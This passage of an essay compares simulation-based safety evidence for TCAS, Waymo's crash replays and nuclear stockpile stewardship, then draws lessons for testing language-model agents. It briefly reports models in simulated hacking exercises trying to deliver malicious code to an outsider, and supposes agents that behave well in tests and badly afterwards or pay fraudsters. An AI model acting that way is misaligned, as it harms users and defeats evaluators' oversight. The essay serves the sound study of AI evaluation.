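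Engineers therefore simulate close encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes an encounter model built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model preserves how air traffic controllers' instructions make the paths of two aircraft depend on each other. Engineers draw many encounters from such a model and count how many become near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk about eightfold when one of the two aircraft has it.

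The radar data make the encounters realistic, but the simulated pilots are much less realistic. TCAS chooses its advice on the assumption that the pilot will wait five seconds and then climb or descend with constant acceleration. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning to search for likely failures of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Its simulated pilots also carried on as planned during a delay and then followed the advice. Such a search can't find a collision caused by a pilot who disobeys, however thorough it is.

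Real pilots often don't behave like this. In 2007, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on how pilots near Boston had responded to TCAS. Only 13% of the responses were as quick and strong as the system assumes, and about a quarter went in the opposite direction. Some of these pilots may have had a good reason, such as being able to see the other aircraft. To see how much obedience matters, suppose that the system cuts the risk eightfold when the pilot obeys and that a share a of pilots ignore it. The remaining risk is then

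a + (1 − a)/8

of what it would be without the system. If a is 25%, this comes to about 34%, so the risk falls less than threefold instead of eightfold. Pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises could make it worse still.

In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but a controller told the second crew to descend. The second crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and that the rules at the time didn't make clear whose instructions took priority. Pilots must now follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and are expected to respond within five seconds under the international standard.

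In effect, the regulators responded to an inaccurate pilot model by trying to make real pilots behave more like it. Similarly, developers who have tested an AI agent only without internet access can deploy it without internet access. But the method has limits with people. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* also reports a simulator study in which crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to switch it to traffic warnings only or even put it on standby.

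A more realistic pilot model can introduce new inaccuracies. Unlike the standard model, *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) lets pilots choose whether to follow advice from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. But it leaves out later changes to that advice, so each pilot manoeuvres at most once. TCAS did change its advice before the collision over Überlingen, telling one crew to climb faster and the other to descend faster.

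The rate of mid-air collisions between jets has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. TCAS probably helped, but so did better radar and training, which means the fall can't confirm the estimate from the simulations. Katz and colleagues also describe how TCAS, whose designers assumed the airspace of the 1990s, gave more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic became denser.

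### Driving: old crashes and new miles

In 2021 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a simulated replay of 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Its researchers reconstructed each crash and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When a crash involved two vehicles, they could test the software in both roles, which gave 91 simulations in total. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. Where it replaced the other driver, it avoided the crash in 32 of 39 simulations and made it less severe in four. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

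The scenarios came from real crashes, so the researchers did not have to invent them. But they had to work out speeds and positions from records made afterwards, and the other road users followed their reconstructed paths even when the Waymo drove differently from the original driver. A real driver might have braked or swerved in response.

Avoiding a crash that a drunk or distracted person failed to avoid is also a fairly easy test. In 2022 Waymo's researchers compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always sober and attentive. Each took the place of a driver who hadn't started the conflict in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%.

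Waymo has since driven far enough to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. Its data up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. They show roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and roughly 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company produced both the replay and these figures, but US regulators require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check the counts.

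It is tempting to say that the road data confirmed the replay, since the software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92%. But the two percentages measure different things. A replay shows what share of human crashes the software would avoid, whereas the rate on the road also includes crashes that only the software would have:

new rate = old rate × (1 − share avoided) + rate of new kinds of crash

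Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance and the software avoids 90 of them. If it causes five new crashes, the total falls by 85%. If it causes 40, the total falls by 50%. The replay gives a 90% reduction in both cases.

Driverless cars have failed in new ways. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who knew she was there would be very unlikely to do this, so a collection of human crashes probably wouldn't include such a case. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin in 2025, and the company recalled its software even though no child had been hurt.

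The replay also concerned fatal crashes, and the road data are still too limited to show much about those. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles of average driving. Cars no safer than average would have a roughly one-in-five chance of covering that distance without a death. The injury figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. This agrees with the replay's general conclusion, but the injury figures can't show that its 92% was accurate.

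### Nuclear weapons: a margin larger than the uncertainty

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Since then, the directors of its weapons laboratories have had to report every year on whether the warheads still work, without exploding any. The laboratories can test most parts directly, since detonators, batteries and radar fuses don't need a nuclear explosion. They also detonate the conventional explosives around a metal that can't start a chain reaction, and X-ray the metal as it compresses. Other experiments use real plutonium, but too little of it, or too lightly compressed, to sustain a chain reaction.

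These experiments can't show what happens once the nuclear explosion starts. For that, the laboratories rely on simulation and the records of old tests. They run today's programs on a design tested decades ago and compare the results with the original measurements. This is a real check if nobody has adjusted the program to fit that test. But for a long time, the programs contained adjustable factors, known as knobs, that stood in for physics nobody understood. The knobs helped simulations match the old tests but might have hidden errors that cancelled each other out. In the 2000s, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a physical explanation for one large discrepancy and could replace the knob that had compensated for it.

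The warheads are also getting older than any that the United States exploded in a test. To study ageing, researchers added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to samples, which made them accumulate radiation damage many times faster than normal. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the plutonium in most types of warhead should last more than 100 years. Accelerated testing of a component like this assumes that fast damage has the same effects as slow damage.

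To combine such evidence, the laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. A typical warhead has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. Let M be the difference between the expected output and the minimum needed, and U the combined uncertainty in both. The laboratories want

M/U > 1

by a comfortable amount. With made-up units, suppose that the first stage should produce 130 and the second needs 100, so M is 30. The uncertainty is 12 for the simulated output, 9 for the minimum and 8 for ageing. If the three errors are independent, U = √(12² + 9² + 8²) = 17, and the ratio is about 1.8. If all three could be at their worst together, U = 12 + 9 + 8 = 29, and the ratio is only 1.03.

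When the ratio is too low, engineers can reduce the uncertainty with more experiments or increase the margin, for example by replacing an ageing part earlier. But the method is only as good as the estimate of U. If the simulation's error were actually 24, the ratio would fall to 1.1 even with independent errors, and to 0.7 if the errors were added together. U also omits any effect that nobody has thought of. In 2009 a panel of the US National Academies endorsed the approach but urged the laboratories to develop it further.

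No later explosion has shown whether the laboratories are right. The nearest check is a different experiment at Livermore, where scientists relied on simulations to plan the ignition of a capsule of fusion fuel with a giant laser by 2012. They fell far short and didn't achieve ignition until December 2022. A fuel capsule differs from a warhead, and the laboratories didn't have a thousand earlier capsule tests to learn from. Still, the failure is a reason to distrust their simulations more the further a weapon departs from designs that were exploded in tests. For this reason, the laboratories themselves are cautious about changing a tested design.

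### Multiplying by a safety factor

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by adding a fixed margin. An aircraft's structure, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Similarly, someone who distrusts a testbed could multiply the agent's failure rate in it by a safety factor before making a decision.

Suppose a simulated bill-paying agent sends money to the wrong person in 2 of every 100,000 tasks, and a regulator will accept up to 50. The agent passes if the simulated error rate is multiplied by a safety factor of 10, which gives 20, but fails if the factor is 30, which gives 60. The result depends on the choice of safety factor, which the test itself can't determine.

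Aircraft engineers can check their safety margin by testing a real aircraft. Kovatchev and colleagues mention the Boeing 777, the first airliner designed entirely on computers, as a precedent for testing in simulation. Boeing still bent a real 777's wings until they broke, at 1.54 times the greatest expected load. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a disaster that an agent might cause, because they would have to let the disaster happen often enough to measure its rate.

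A defender could reply that data from harmless tasks can set the factor. Suppose that a tester has compared simulated and real failure rates for n kinds of failure and takes the largest underestimate as the factor. If the next kind of failure is no different in character from the others, the chance that it exceeds the factor is

1/(n + 1)

because each of the n + 1 kinds is equally likely to have the largest underestimate. With 20 kinds the chance is about 5%. In OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the worst underestimate was 21-fold, so 21 would be the factor. A rounder and more natural choice, such as 10, would have been too small for that case.

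But this argument holds only if the next failure is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and dangerous failures usually differ from them. If Sheahan and Carroll had based a factor on their forecasts for ordinary chat, it would have been far too small for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. The right factor can also change when somebody repairs the testbed, as OpenAI did after finding the cause of its 21-fold error.

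Multiplying a failure rate by a factor also does nothing when the rate is zero, as it was in SimuHome's 240 runs with a light. A careful tester would multiply the upper limit of 1.2% instead, but a factor of 10 then gives 12%, and the camera in the real home recorded failures in 17.5% of trials.

Leaving out the safety factor amounts to setting it to 1. The tester can avoid choosing a factor by reporting how wrong the simulator would have to be to change the decision. For the bill-paying agent, this is 50/2 = 25. The regulator can then judge whether a 25-fold underestimate is plausible for this simulator and this kind of failure, and everyone can see that the decision depends on that judgement. If a twofold underestimate would change the decision, the margin may be too small, because the first version of the diabetes simulator missed about half of the low-glucose episodes.

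### What testers of language-model agents can borrow

Developers of agents based on language models can use most of these kinds of evidence, but their models change within months. Airlines have used TCAS since the 1990s, and Katz and colleagues note that even small changes to it require extensive analysis. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states that, for robots, old evidence cannot be presumed valid after a material change, and a new language model is a very large change. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

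| Evidence | Example for an agent that handles payments | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Check that the bank's software blocks payments over a limit | Still valid for that software |
| Past accidents | Replay a case in which an agent paid a fraudster | Run again, although the new model may have read about the case |
| Nearby harmless cases | Compare simulated and real refunds of one dollar | Run again |
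| Independent models | Use simulated customers from several developers | Keep the customers, repeat the runs |
| Margins | Increase the pressure on the agent until it breaks a rule | Measure again |
| Staged release | Start with 100 customers and human approval | Start again, perhaps with shorter stages |

Component test results stay valid longest because they concern the parts around the language model, which can stay the same when the model changes. A payment limit, for example, is ordinary software, and a tester can try to break it without using a language model. If the limit works, it also protects against an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Nobody can take the model itself apart and test its honesty and its arithmetic separately, the way a weapons engineer tests a detonator and a battery.

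A system can be unsafe even when each of its components works. Suppose a bank's software blocks any payment over $500. It passes every test, and then an AI agent pays a fraudster $499 twenty times in one day. A daily limit of $500 per customer would cap that loss, but if 10,000 customers use the same agent and the same trick works on all of them, they could still lose $5 million in a day. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse". The bank therefore also needs a daily limit on the total for all customers.

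Independent models are also harder to find because models built separately can share weaknesses. The two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons use their own programs and check each other's assessments, but both rely on the same past nuclear tests. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so simulated customers built on them may all be too polite in the same way.

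Margins are difficult for a different reason. A warhead's output can be well above its minimum, but an agent either pays the fraudster or doesn't. A tester could create a scale by making simulated fraudsters increasingly insistent. If the agent gives in only after 40 messages and real fraudsters rarely send more than ten, it has a margin, but only against insistence. The same agent might pay at once if the first message contains a forged invoice, and nobody has a complete list of such tricks from which to estimate U.

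Staged release comes closest to the missing trial because the customers and their money are real. Reid and colleagues recommend stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, together with simulations, observational data and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The insulin trials followed this pattern, starting with patients in hospital before anyone used a system at home. The hospital stage was useful because staff measured glucose often enough to notice a problem and could treat it. A bank would similarly have to check payments soon enough to reverse them. If it finds out about fraud only when customers complain, a first month without complaints is little evidence that the system is safe.

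A larger stage can reveal rarer mistakes. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tasks. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and the developer replaces the model after 90 days. Even if the agent completes all 90,000 tasks without a serious mistake, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 30,000, and the count restarts with the new model. A popular agent could complete as many tasks in an hour, but it would expose many more people before anyone had read the results.

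Staged release is defensible only when people can bear and repair the first failure. Those exposed should also have agreed to the risk, as the volunteers in the insulin trials had but the pedestrian under the Cruise car had not. For an agent that controls a chemical plant or advises on launching missiles, the first failure could be the disaster itself, so monitoring would come too late.

Evidence about a test method can accumulate, even though evidence about each model soon goes out of date. If a developer forecasts the failure rates of five successive models and then publishes what happened, outsiders can see how wrong the forecasts usually are. This would be the kind of track record Winsberg has in mind, and OpenAI's comparisons across releases are a start. The method could still fail with the sixth model, just as AISI's simulated internet passed as real with most models but not with GPT-6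 Astra.

A user with a dangerous task could also keep using the same model, as the weapons laboratories avoid changing a tested design. Evidence about the model would then have years to build up instead of months. But the user would be keeping the model's known faults while attackers kept finding new ways to exploit them, and would need a contract that stops the developer from withdrawing the model.
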